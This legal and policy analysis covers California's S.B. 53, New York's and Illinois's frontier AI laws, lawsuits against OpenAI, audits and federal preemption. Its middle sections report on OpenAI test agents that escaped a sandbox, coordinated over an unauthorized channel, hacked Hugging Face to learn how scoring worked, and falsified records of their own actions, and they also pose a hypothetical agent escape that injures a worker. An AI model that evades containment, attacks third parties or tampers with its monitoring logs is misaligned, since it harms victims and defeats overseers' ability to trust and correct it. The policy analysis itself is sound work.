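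The clearest sign of reputational pressure so far came in August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI said S.B. 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*), though it had opposed the law before (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). But the pressure came from an attack on another company, not from anything S.B. 53 had made OpenAI publish. The state said the intrusion didn't meet the law's threshold for a report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

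Anyone who sues a company can also quote its public promises against it. Florida has no frontier AI law, but its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 under a state law against deceptive trade practices, alleging among other things that they had falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe.

California Attorney General Bonta's November suit against OpenAI relies on similar law. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models under strict control while failing to follow its own internal policies. The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not S.B. 53.

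The Unfair Competition Law, an old consumer law, may threaten a developer more than S.B. 53, which was written for AI developers. The consumer law's maximum penalty is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). One defendant would need 400 violations to reach a single maximum fine under S.B. 53. But if a court counted each of a million misled customers as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. Bonta is also asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and surrender any profits from them.

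Investigators can also learn what companies leave out of their public documents. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. A company that expects investigators to read its records has a reason to follow its own policies, but also to keep fewer records.

Getting those records is slow. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information," along with blog posts and redacted messages. If his account is right, a state with subpoena power still had to go to court for the rest. Discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence, may eventually produce those records, but long after the tests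 in question. The threat of discovery can deter a company from taking risks in the future, but it doesn't help the state learn about the risks the company is taking now.

An employee can report a danger much sooner. Early drafts of S.B. 53 also allowed contractors and board members to qualify as whistleblowers. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, legislators narrowed the definition to employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. San Francisco Public Press notes that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, so the change excluded a large part of the workforce. Sunny Gandhi of Encode told the outlet that companies had worried about losing trade secrets and about people using the protections unfairly.

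The act protects safety staff who warn of a catastrophic danger before any harm occurs, so San Francisco Public Press seems too pessimistic when it argues that the law mostly protects reports made after somebody has been hurt. Ignoring a published framework was only a breach of company policy before 2026, but it is now illegal. An engineer on another team who reports that the company skipped a promised test can therefore probably rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report illegal conduct.

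This may be the most useful effect of making frameworks binding, but again it depends on what the company promised. Money is another obstacle. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, told a Senate committee in 2024 that departing staff risked losing all their equity if they didn't sign an agreement not to criticize the company. S.B. 53 doesn't mention such agreements, according to San Francisco Public Press. At a fast-growing company, an employee's shares can be worth far more than the salary the law protects.

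### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Bullock worries that when Illinois's audits begin in 2028, auditors will compete to be lenient because developers choose and pay them. The state bans fees that depend on the result, so a developer may not pay extra for a favorable report, but it can still hire a more lenient auditor the following year.

But companies pay their financial auditors too, and few people think that makes those audits worthless. Gallagher treats financial auditing as a model for AI. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private nonprofit, writes the accounting rules, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, oversees the board. In Illinois, the developer will write the standard as well as pay for the audit, and the state has no system for licensing auditors or revoking their licenses.

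An Illinois audit would still have improved on what happened with GPT-5.3-Codex. An auditor with access to OpenAI's unredacted records would have had to state in writing whether the company had substantially complied with its framework. A lenient auditor might have accepted that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but the public and the attorney general could have read a redacted version of that opinion and challenged it. Because Illinois requires only one audit a year, it would probably have come months after the release. It would therefore have done more to discourage later violations than to prevent this one.

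Even a strict auditor can't make up for an empty framework. Gallagher expects that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to satisfy. Audits could also lead developers to promise less in their frameworks, since every precise commitment gives the auditor something to find fault with. Illinois's audit requirement should therefore help most with companies that have already made demanding promises, and least with companies like xAI.

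On 18 November 2026, California's Governor Newsom proposed to address both problems with baseline safety standards for developers and mandatory third-party oversight (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). Outside reviewers could then check a company's conduct against rules it hadn't written. His proposal would also let the state shut down AI systems in an emergency and would cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

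## The Hugging Face intrusion as a test of California's law

Newsom made his November proposals after an incident exposed a gap in S.B. 53. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in an internal test broke into Hugging Face. The law had been in force for six months and plainly applied to OpenAI, but state officials concluded that the company had no duty to report the break-in. California has since pursued OpenAI under much older laws.

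### What happened in July

To measure accurately how well its models could hack, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to an environment with no direct internet access, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, starting on 8 July, and had meant to isolate them from one another. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200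 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel OpenAI had not authorized, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face that began on 11 July. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control of its agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack.

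METR's evidence covers the agents' behavior much better than it covers OpenAI's. OpenAI chose the dates and subjects, kept its own investigation and planned fixes out of scope, and could redact anything that wasn't public. METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It had to rely on AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable" for much of the reading, so its counts are estimates. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, well before the period it let METR examine. There is therefore still a dispute over what OpenAI knew before July, which matters most for its legal liability.

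### Why the state required no report

At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Three of the four clauses defining a critical safety incident in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) support him.

The clauses on stolen model weights and on loss of control both require death or bodily injury. OpenAI clearly lost control of its models, but there is no sign that anyone was hurt. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* traces the injury condition to late amendments. Before Newsom signed the bill, San Francisco Public Press reported that legislators had weakened its rule on reporting hacks in this way. Without that condition, the July attack would clearly have been covered.

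The clause on catastrophic risk partly fits the intrusion. The agents' conduct matched two of the three kinds the law lists: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. The law also covers intangible property, so stolen data could count as a loss. But nothing suggests that the damage came near $1 billion. A lawyer could argue that the clause covers any harm from an activity that risked a catastrophe, even if the harm was small. That reading is strained, because the risk of a billion-dollar loss most naturally "materializes" when a loss of that size occurs.

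The clause on models that deceive their developers to get around controls or monitoring is harder to dismiss, since it doesn't require any injury. METR found that agents extensively researched how to falsify, edit or delete the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. These made it look as if an agent had run one command when it had run another, which is deceptive in any ordinary sense.

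OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not the company. But OpenAI ran the scorer, and anyone investigating the attack had to rely on the same transcripts.

The clause also excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior." Here "this behavior" means deceiving the developer, so the exclusion would cover a test of whether a model lies about its work. Because OpenAI designed the July test to measure hacking, the exclusion doesn't seem to apply to agents that falsified their records without being asked to. KQED reads the law as expressly excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the exclusion is narrower than that and appears only in this clause.

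The state's best argument is the clause's last condition, that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk." The falsifications were minor, and the agents were trying to get a passing score. But hundreds of agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack together, and some of them worked on hiding evidence from whoever would check. A judge could reasonably decide either way, and no court appears to have interpreted the clause.

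Snow testified 16 days before METR published its findings, so he may not have known about the falsified records. His office also told Mission Local that S.B. 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable." This statement is true but doesn't explain how the office interprets the deception clause.

Even if the clause applied, the 15-day deadline would start only when the developer discovered an incident, and S.B. 53 sets no minimum for how closely a developer must monitor its models. A company with poor monitoring discovers fewer incidents and so has less to report. In July, OpenAI learned of the attack from the victim. California requires companies that suffer a data breach to disclose it, but KQED found no comparable public disclosure rule for companies whose models do the hacking.

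### Duties that didn't depend on an incident

According to Constantin, Politico reported that the attack fell outside both California's disclosure rules and its enforcement rules. The enforcement claim is probably too broad, because several duties in S.B. 53 apply whether or not a critical safety incident has occurred.

California's law requires OpenAI's safety framework to cover internal use. If OpenAI promised in the framework to monitor agents during internal tests and failed to, it broke the law even though nobody was hurt. The duty to send the state summaries of risks from internal use probably applied too. The Legislature didn't define "internal use," but it would be odd to exclude tens of thousands of agents running on the company's own systems. The summaries are confidential, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI had warned the state about this kind of test.

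S.B. 53's ban on misleading statements may also apply. According to the California Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, despite its public assurances of strict control. Even if that is right, the state would have to show that the assurances concerned catastrophic risk and not just ordinary security. OpenAI could defend itself by showing that it made them reasonably and in good faith.

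Legislators could not tell whether OpenAI had complied. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

### Bonta's investigation

By early September, Bonta had opened a formal investigation. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start," according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes Politico's reporting.

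Bonta already had some leverage over OpenAI. In 2025 he was one of the officials who cleared its restructuring into a for-profit company, and in return he got a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. OpenAI presumably can't change that agreement without the attorney general's consent, though it can rewrite its safety framework at any time. It isn't clear whether the committee's reviews had to cover tests of unreleased models, such as the one in which the intrusion began.

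Bonta could bargain for the commitments because OpenAI had started as a charity and needed his approval to restructure. He lacks that leverage over developers that started as businesses.

Bonta served the subpoena in late September. The California Department of Justice described it as part of an investigation into incidents caused by OpenAI's models, and said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. According to Bonta, the investigation obtained little from OpenAI beyond its admission of more than 80 losses of control.

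### The lawsuit of 16 November

California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, and its opening pages, which set out the state's case, don't mention S.B. 53. Bonta evidently didn't think he needed S.B. 53, but it could still come in indirectly because the Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that are unlawful under another statute.

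The attorney general had practical reasons to prefer the older laws. S.B. 53 would have required him to connect the attack to catastrophic risk and allowed him to seek only a capped fine. The complaint seeks an injunction, civil penalties, "abatement" (an order to remove the danger) and other equitable relief. Barmann (2026) says in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that the state is seeking monetary damages, but civil penalties punish the defendant and go to the government, while damages would compensate a victim such as Hugging Face.

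The unfair competition claim is about what OpenAI told customers and the public about its monitoring and test environments, so it doesn't depend on how much damage the agents did. A developer that made no public claims about its testing would therefore be harder to sue.

The nuisance claim is about the danger itself, so staying silent would not have protected OpenAI from it. A public nuisance has to affect a community or a considerable number of people, but the July attack hit one company. The complaint therefore treats the attack as one of many. It alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked databases of widely used code, informational websites and foreign government databases holding health information, and that they gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI itself. It argues that almost anything connected to the internet could be at risk next time.

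California courts have interpreted nuisance law broadly before. In 2017 an appeals court upheld an order making former lead paint manufacturers pay to remove hazards from older homes. But the paint was already on the walls, while most of the people Bonta says OpenAI has endangered have not yet been harmed. He will have to persuade a judge that the way a company tests software can be a nuisance because of the harm it might cause.

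OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, complained that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major laboratory has found, Barmann reports. He added that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and will keep working with Bonta's office. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed breakouts. Other companies' failures don't excuse OpenAI's, but the suit could discourage disclosure. Much of what the public knows about July comes from OpenAI's decision to publish an account and give METR access. While drafting its report, METR worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. A lawsuit could discourage them far more. Mandatory reports would reduce this problem, because a company could no longer avoid attention by keeping quiet.

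### Other states use the same laws

A state can pursue a developer under consumer-protection or nuisance law without a frontier AI law. In a 4 August letter to OpenAI, signed with other states, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, complained that the company had not made sure its supposedly sealed-off test environment was sealed off (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). According to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*, 15 Republican attorneys general told Altman to preserve documents and halt certain high-risk tests, citing possible violations of consumer law. A letter can't compel a company to stop a test, but it warns the company that destroying records could count against it in court.

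Florida had already sued. Its complaint of 1 June has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office also wants to hold Altman personally liable, which might influence an executive more than a fine on the company would.

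The Florida suit came five weeks before the July attack, but it gave OpenAI little reason to change how the company isolated a hacking test, because the suit was about the safety of ChatGPT's users. General laws against deception and unreasonable danger are limited as a control on developers, because a developer learns what they require of a particular test only after something has gone wrong and a court has ruled.

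### The four questions

Applied to July, the four-question test gives different results for S.B. 53 and for the older laws.

| | S.B. 53 | Unfair competition and nuisance law |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Yes | Yes, though the nuisance theory is untested for AI |
| Constraint | Only what OpenAI promised in its framework | No specific rule before July; a court could now impose one |
| Feedback | No incident report, on the state's reading | Subpoenas and, later, discovery |
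| Correction | A fine, if OpenAI broke another duty | Injunction, abatement and penalties, if the state wins |

S.B. 53 made little visible difference. It may have helped out of public view, through the confidential summaries or by making employees feel safer speaking up. Legislators could also compare its definition with a real event and see fairly precisely what was missing. The older laws let Bonta demand records and go to court, but he first used his subpoena power more than two months after the attack.

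Both kinds of law also relied on OpenAI, which didn't know what its own agents were doing. In Leveson's terms, OpenAI was the controller closest to the process, and its feedback had failed before the state's did. Some of the agents had tampered with the transcripts used to monitor them. Even with better reporting rules, a state can learn from a developer only what the developer itself has noticed.

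### OpenAI's request to amend S.B. 53

OpenAI's proposal partly addresses this. On 21 August, OpenAI became the first major laboratory to ask California to change S.B. 53, according to Constantin. It wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

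The monitoring duty is the most valuable part of the amendment, because a developer would no longer benefit from failing to look for incidents. The extension to training and evaluation would change less than it appears to, because S.B. 53 already covers incidents inside a company, and the state's reporting form must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use. The extension would mainly remove doubts about the evaluation exclusion and about models that haven't yet used enough computing power to pass the threshold.

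OpenAI's narrow definition of a serious incident covers conduct that could get past a third party's security and "compromise the third party's confidential information." A law that adopted this wording would cover a repeat of the Hugging Face attack in July. It wouldn't obviously cover agents that take over their own developer's systems, as Bonta says OpenAI's did. It also might not cover the hijacking of a German website in May, which Reuters linked to OpenAI's agents, if no confidential information was at risk.

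Wiener's view of his own law changed over the summer. In July he told KQED that S.B. 53 was "meaningful and impactful," though he didn't consider the work finished. By September he told Mission Local that S.B. 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right, since that bill's list of reportable incidents included a model acting without a user's request. But to be reportable, the incident also had to demonstrably raise the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument it can make about the deception clause. Calvin put more weight on the audits S.B. 1047 would have required, which might have found weak containment before July.

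Newsom's office replied that S.B. 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." Two members of Congress who had opposed S.B. 1047, Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they had no regrets, and Khanna still wanted the federal government to regulate. In the Carnegie report on implementing S.B. 53, Ziosi, Singer and their coauthors say California still has work to do on the reporting of serious incidents. One of them, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which will have to interpret the definition in the next case.

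OpenAI made its request ten days before the legislative session ended on 31 August, and no amendment appears to have passed. Newsom's November proposals would go further than OpenAI's, but he leaves office in January, so a new governor and legislature will decide on both.

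## Where state and federal rules overlap, clash or leave gaps

By the end of 2026, OpenAI was dealing with attorneys general in California, Florida and more than a dozen other states. Most relied on consumer-protection or nuisance law, so preempting the three frontier laws would have given the company almost no relief. The case for a single national rule still relies heavily on the claim that state AI laws form an unworkable patchwork, but whether they do depends on which laws are counted.

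### Counting bills and counting laws

State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and supporters of preemption often cite totals of that size. Most bills never pass, so companies spend nothing complying with them. Those that pass cover very different subjects. Levy found legislatures working on chatbots that talk to children, AI that employers use, and the prevention of catastrophes. Only the last specifically targets frontier developers. Some enacted laws impose no requirements on companies. Virginia's S.B. 384 requires a state commission to study outside verification of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, though earlier versions would have set up a licensing system for the verifiers.

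A company that trains a frontier model usually sells a chatbot too, so it must also follow state laws on children and consumers, which can differ considerably. But the FRONTIER Act, the main preemption bill in the House, exempts laws on children and on the use of AI. It would override the three state laws that are most consistent with one another and leave most of the differing state rules in place.

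The White House may have lost interest in targeting S.B. 53. Phillips-Robins and Singer report that a leaked draft of Trump's December 2025 order cited it as an example of a burdensome state law, but the published order doesn't mention it. They wrote in February 2026 that the predicted large number of new state rules had not materialized for frontier AI, and that developers did not yet face a substantial extra burden. Illinois has since added a third law, which requires audits that the other two do not.

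Lawyers who advise the companies differ on how similar the state laws are. Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, calls New York's 72-hour deadline a "marked departure" from California's 15 days. Davis Wright Tremaine, writing after Illinois acted, sees a common state model emerging. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, compares those two laws clause by clause and mostly supports Davis Wright Tremaine's view.

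The laws could still diverge, because New York's new office, DIGIT, can write rules. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) suggests one such rule, which would require developers to send their frameworks to the office. That rule would burden developers very little, but many such rules could give New York its own reporting system.

### What the duplication costs

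Phillips-Robins and Singer base their judgment on how closely the texts match, not on what companies spend. Counting the documents that a large developer will owe from 2027 gives a rough idea of the extra work:

- One published framework, written to New York's slightly fuller standard, can serve California and New York, and Illinois from 2028.
- One transparency report per release can serve all three states, if its summaries are machine-readable.
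- Summaries of internal-use risk go to three offices. On the default schedule that makes twelve submissions a year, though the developer need write only four summaries.
- New York and Illinois each require a registration.
- Illinois alone requires an audit, from 2028.

Most of the duplication is in the summaries. If a lawyer spent 40 hours at $1,000 an hour adapting and sending each of the eight extra summaries, the total would be $320,000 a year, or about 0.06 percent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. Both the hours and the hourly rate are invented and probably too high.

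The audit will probably cost much more, but it doesn't duplicate anything because no other state requires one. A company that objects to paying for it is objecting to audits themselves, and would have the same objection to the FRONTIER Act.

Khan, who writes for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, raises a better objection in a commentary on OpenAI's federal blueprint. Audits and tests before release act as a "tollbooth" for start-ups trying to become frontier companies, and whether they protect incumbents depends on where the threshold is set and who pays. Under the state laws, the largest costs begin at $500 million in revenue, and a company that size can probably afford them.

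### One incident under three laws

The laws differ most clearly in their reporting deadlines, which a hypothetical case illustrates. Suppose Northlake, a large frontier developer in San Francisco, sells a model in all fifty states and also runs copies of it as agents on its own computers. At 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027, one agent escapes a test environment. That afternoon it interferes with the controls of a cold-storage plant in Ohio, and leaking ammonia injures a worker. All three laws will be in force by then, except for Illinois's framework and audit duties.

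No deadline has started yet because Northlake hasn't noticed the incident. On Tuesday morning, the plant's security staff trace the commands and call Northlake, whose engineers find matching records by 2 p.m. Even though Ohio has no frontier law, this is a critical safety incident under all three laws because Northlake has lost control of a frontier model and someone is hurt.

At 2 p.m. the agent can still reach the plant's controls, which poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Northlake therefore has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. None of the laws requires this authority to be in California, New York or Illinois, so one call to the right agency in Ohio could satisfy all three.

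The call probably doesn't replace the written reports. In California and New York the ordinary deadline is "subject to" the 24-hour rule, so a lawyer might argue that the emergency call is enough. The Illinois text doesn't contain those words, and Northlake would be unwise to rely on the argument anywhere.

The 72-hour periods in New York and Illinois end at 2 p.m. on Friday. But the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) also mentions 72 hours from the company's "determination" that an incident has occurred. If Northlake's lawyers don't determine this until 4 p.m. on Thursday, the company could claim it has until Sunday. The section doesn't specify which deadline applies, so Friday is safer.

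| Deadline | Who must receive the report | Who else may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 3 March, 2 p.m. (24 hours) | An appropriate authority, such as the police, under all three laws | Depends on that authority's own rules |
| Friday 5 March, 2 p.m. (72 hours) | New York: DIGIT | Other governmental entities, at DIGIT's discretion |
| Friday 5 March, 2 p.m. (72 hours) | Illinois: emergency management agency and attorney general | Governor, legislature, federal government, appropriate state agencies |
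| Wednesday 17 March (15 days) | California: Office of Emergency Services | Governor, legislature, federal government, appropriate state agencies |

The written reports are short and require nearly the same facts. Northlake could write one page by Friday, send it to all four offices, and amend it as the investigation continues. The same text could satisfy all three laws, but Northlake would have to file it in each state because no state accepts a report made to another state as a substitute. If Northlake told nobody, each attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation, or up to $3 million in total.

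The public can't obtain any of these state reports through a records request. The next incident summaries from California and New York would be due on 1 January 2028, ten months after the worker was hurt, and Illinois's a year later. The summaries leave out names, so anyone adding up the three states' totals might count the Ohio accident three times.

New York's act requires a link to the state, so it may not cover an unreleased Northlake model that runs only in a California data center. The reporting rules in California and Illinois have no such limit.

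### Duties that could conflict

A developer can meet both a 15-day deadline and a 72-hour deadline by meeting the shorter one. Most differences among the three laws are like this, and a company that follows the strictest state requirement on each point will comply with all of them. Anthropic could also comply with both the export-control directive of June 2026 and the frontier laws, because the directive restricted access to its models and none of those laws required it to keep offering them.

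Secrecy is more likely to cause a real conflict. Suppose a federal agency investigates the Ohio accident and tells Northlake to keep the technical details secret, while California requires a plain description of what happened. Developers may redact the documents they publish to protect national security, but the redaction clause doesn't mention incident reports. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the final text of S.B. 53, contains two other provisions that could resolve the conflict. The act doesn't apply where federal law preempts it or where it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a developer and a federal body.

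The contract exception could be important because a developer helps write its own contracts. If a testing agreement with CAISI counts as a contract and promises confidentiality, the company and the agency could agree to exempt the company from part of S.B. 53 without an act of Congress. The word "strictly" presumably limits the exception to cases where the company can't comply with both the contract and the statute. New York's act has no such exception, so Northlake would have to argue there that federal law itself excused it from complying.

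Emergency powers could cause a more dangerous clash. Newsom wants California to be able to shut down AI systems, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model. If either government could stop a model, they would share control like plant operators who can each abort an operation, which is usually safe. The danger would arise if one government could also order a model to keep running, for example because the military was using it.

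### Overlapping reports and equivalent federal rules

Officials in all three states must review Northlake's reports once they arrive, but the statutes don't name a lead investigator or require one state to alert another. New York and Illinois might each assume that California is handling the matter because the company is there, while California might wait for Ohio or the federal government to act. Overlapping responsibilities led to the missing test in the Milstar satellite case in the same way.

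The states address duplicate reporting by accepting an equivalent federal rule in place of their own. In California, the Office of Emergency Services must first adopt a regulation naming the federal law, regulation or guidance document, and a developer must then declare that it will follow the one named.

This convenience could leave California with less information. The federal rule need not require any report to the state, so the Office of Emergency Services might never hear of an incident unless a federal official passed it on. New York avoids this problem by requiring developers to send DIGIT a copy of each report at the same time as they send it to federal authorities.

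Even nonbinding federal guidance can qualify as a standard that developers may opt to follow under a state act. Phillips-Robins and Singer point out that the FCC or another agency could issue such guidance on reporting, and that states could accept it although it wouldn't preempt their laws. Once a developer had opted in, failing to meet the federal standard would violate the state act, so a state attorney general could enforce guidance that is voluntary under federal law.

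Following a federal rule instead would reduce developers' reporting only slightly in California and New York, where the substitution covers only incident reports. A developer would still file eight summaries of internal-use risk a year across the two states on the default schedule. Illinois lets a federal rule replace its whole act, but only if that rule requires outside audits of both incident reporting and risk assessments. Read literally, this holds the federal rule to a stricter standard than the Illinois act itself, whose audit requirement doesn't cover incident reporting.

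The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have had trouble meeting these conditions. Its 15-day deadline was too long for New York and Illinois, and even California could have rejected it because its definition of an incident omitted models that deceive their developers. The FRONTIER Act's reporting rule has a 72-hour deadline and a wider definition of an incident, so it would probably satisfy all three states. But it would also preempt the state reporting duties it satisfied, so the equivalence clauses would no longer apply to anything.

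These clauses would be most useful under a federal floor, such as the one in the SAFE AI Act outline. Developers could report under the federal rule while still meeting the states' other requirements. S.B. 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to align the definitions it recommends with federal ones, as far as the act's purposes allow, so state and federal law could come to cover the same companies without preemption.

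### Ending state law before federal law works

OpenAI's June blueprint proposes what it calls "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy the main duties in the three state laws, add a mandatory CAISI evaluation before release, and then preempt the states. Khan's main criticism is that Congress could preempt state law quickly, before the evaluations and audits are workable. The evaluations need agreed methods for measuring dangerous abilities, loss of control and progress toward AI that improves itself, and the audits need qualified auditors. Khan writes that neither the methods nor enough auditors exist yet, and that building both will take years.

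The June draft's timetable gives an idea of the possible gap. It would have barred states from enforcing their frontier laws for three years and given large developers up to a year to hire a licensed verifier. Suppose that a law on those terms passed on 1 March 2027 and that preemption began the same day:

1. **1 March 2027.** California, New York and Illinois lose the power to enforce most of their frontier rules.
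2. **The rest of 2027.** CAISI hires staff, develops test methods and begins to license verifiers.
3. **1 January 2028.** Illinois's audit duty would have begun, but preemption blocks it.
4. **1 March 2028.** Developers must have hired a federal verifier, if CAISI has licensed any.
5. **1 March 2030.** Preemption expires, whether or not the federal system ever worked properly.

Delay is a realistic fear. Khan cites a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, the government still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident. A delay that long would outlast the three years of preemption.

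The gap would be smaller for some duties than for others. Khan thinks Congress could set up transparency rules fastest, because companies already publish frameworks and reports that could serve as templates. No state law prescribes a particular safety test, so preemption wouldn't remove one. The losses would be Illinois's audits, enforcement of the existing promises if federal officials weren't ready to take it over, and any stricter law that a state would have passed in the meantime. The last loss could be the largest, because the models are improving so fast.

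OpenAI calls for preemption "with this comprehensive federal framework in place," which could mean either once Congress has passed the framework or once the framework is working. Waiting until it is working would be safer, and Congress could require this by suspending each state duty only after the Commerce Department had certified that its federal replacement was operating. The states' equivalence clauses already follow this order. California's reporting duty gives way only after the state has approved a federal substitute, and the state must withdraw its approval if the substitute no longer qualifies.

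Another gap in the blueprint is that CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release but couldn't block them, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The requirement would therefore be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead. Khan also doubts the country needs to build a private auditing industry first, since government staff could assess roughly five frontier developers themselves, perhaps sooner and with more independence.

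### What each level can see

State and federal officials now monitor the same companies at different stages. CAISI's voluntary agreements let it examine a model before release. The states receive a report when the model is released, periodic summaries of internal risks, and notice of serious incidents.

None of the three state laws entitles a state to CAISI's findings. A large developer's transparency report must disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments and summarize the results of assessments made under the developer's own framework. Readers might therefore learn that CAISI had tested a model but not what it found. Even if the report had to include CAISI's results, the company could redact them on national security grounds.

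This weakens state enforcement of frameworks. Suppose Northlake promises not to release a model that can plan an attack on a power grid, then releases one after CAISI finds that it can. California could sue over the broken promise, but the best evidence would be in federal files. Its attorney general could subpoena Northlake's copy of the results, though the company would probably cite its confidentiality agreement and the dispute would go to court. The federal testing framework finished in August is also unpublished, so state officials can't easily find out what the testers look for.

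Information from the states might not reach federal officials either. All three states are allowed to forward incident reports to them, but none has to, so CAISI could test Northlake's next model without knowing about the accident in Ohio. Only Northlake would be sure to have both the test results and the incident records.

Some states can share incident reports more freely than others. New York may send incident reports and internal-use summaries to any "other governmental entities." California and Illinois list who may receive their incident reports, and neither list plainly includes another state. New York could therefore contribute more easily to Narayan's proposed platform for exchanging reports, unless officials in California and Illinois read "appropriate state agencies" to include agencies in other states.

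Classified weapons expertise is even harder to use in model evaluations. Khan writes that the necessary clearances and data-sharing arrangements don't yet exist in usable form, even within the federal government. A state office is unlikely to get classified material before CAISI does.

Two federal proposals would give states more information about developers. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general sign up to receive federal incident reports, but not test results. OpenAI's blueprint would have developers publish CAISI's findings and explain how they responded. A California official could then compare those findings with the promises in a developer's framework.

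## What the courts and the Constitution allow each side to do

Congress could settle most of the dispute over state AI laws by passing a statute. Until it does, opponents have to rely on existing legal powers. They have tried or threatened executive action, conditions on federal money, the constitutional rules on interstate commerce, and the First Amendment. Only the First Amendment seems to seriously threaten the frontier laws, because those laws work mainly by requiring companies to publish documents.

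xAI has been the main challenger in court, and its suits concern neighboring statutes: California's law on training data, Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination, and Minnesota's on AI-made nude images. No suit over S.B. 53 has come to public notice. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* discusses S.B. 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315 as laws that a ruling in the training-data case might damage, and mentions no direct challenge to any of them.

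### What an executive order can displace

The Constitution makes three kinds of federal law supreme over state law: the Constitution itself, statutes passed by Congress, and treaties. A president's instructions to officials are not among them, and have the force of law only where a statute or the Constitution gives the president the power he is using. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills to head off a strike, partly because Congress had earlier declined to give presidents that power. A president who tried to preempt state AI laws by decree would have the same problem, since the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium five months before Trump signed his December 2025 order.

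Trump's order avoids the problem by commanding only federal officials. A president may choose which lawsuits the Justice Department brings and how agencies use their discretion, but the order gives those agencies no new powers. A developer that stopped publishing its safety framework because of the order would have no defense if California sued.

A federal agency can displace state law with a binding rule only on subjects Congress has authorized it to regulate. The best argument for the FCC's authority is that chatbots reach their users over communications networks, and that phone and broadband companies increasingly use AI to run those networks. That argument might support a rule displacing some state laws on how phone companies use AI, but it would be much harder to extend to a law on how OpenAI tests whether its models can help with biological weapons.

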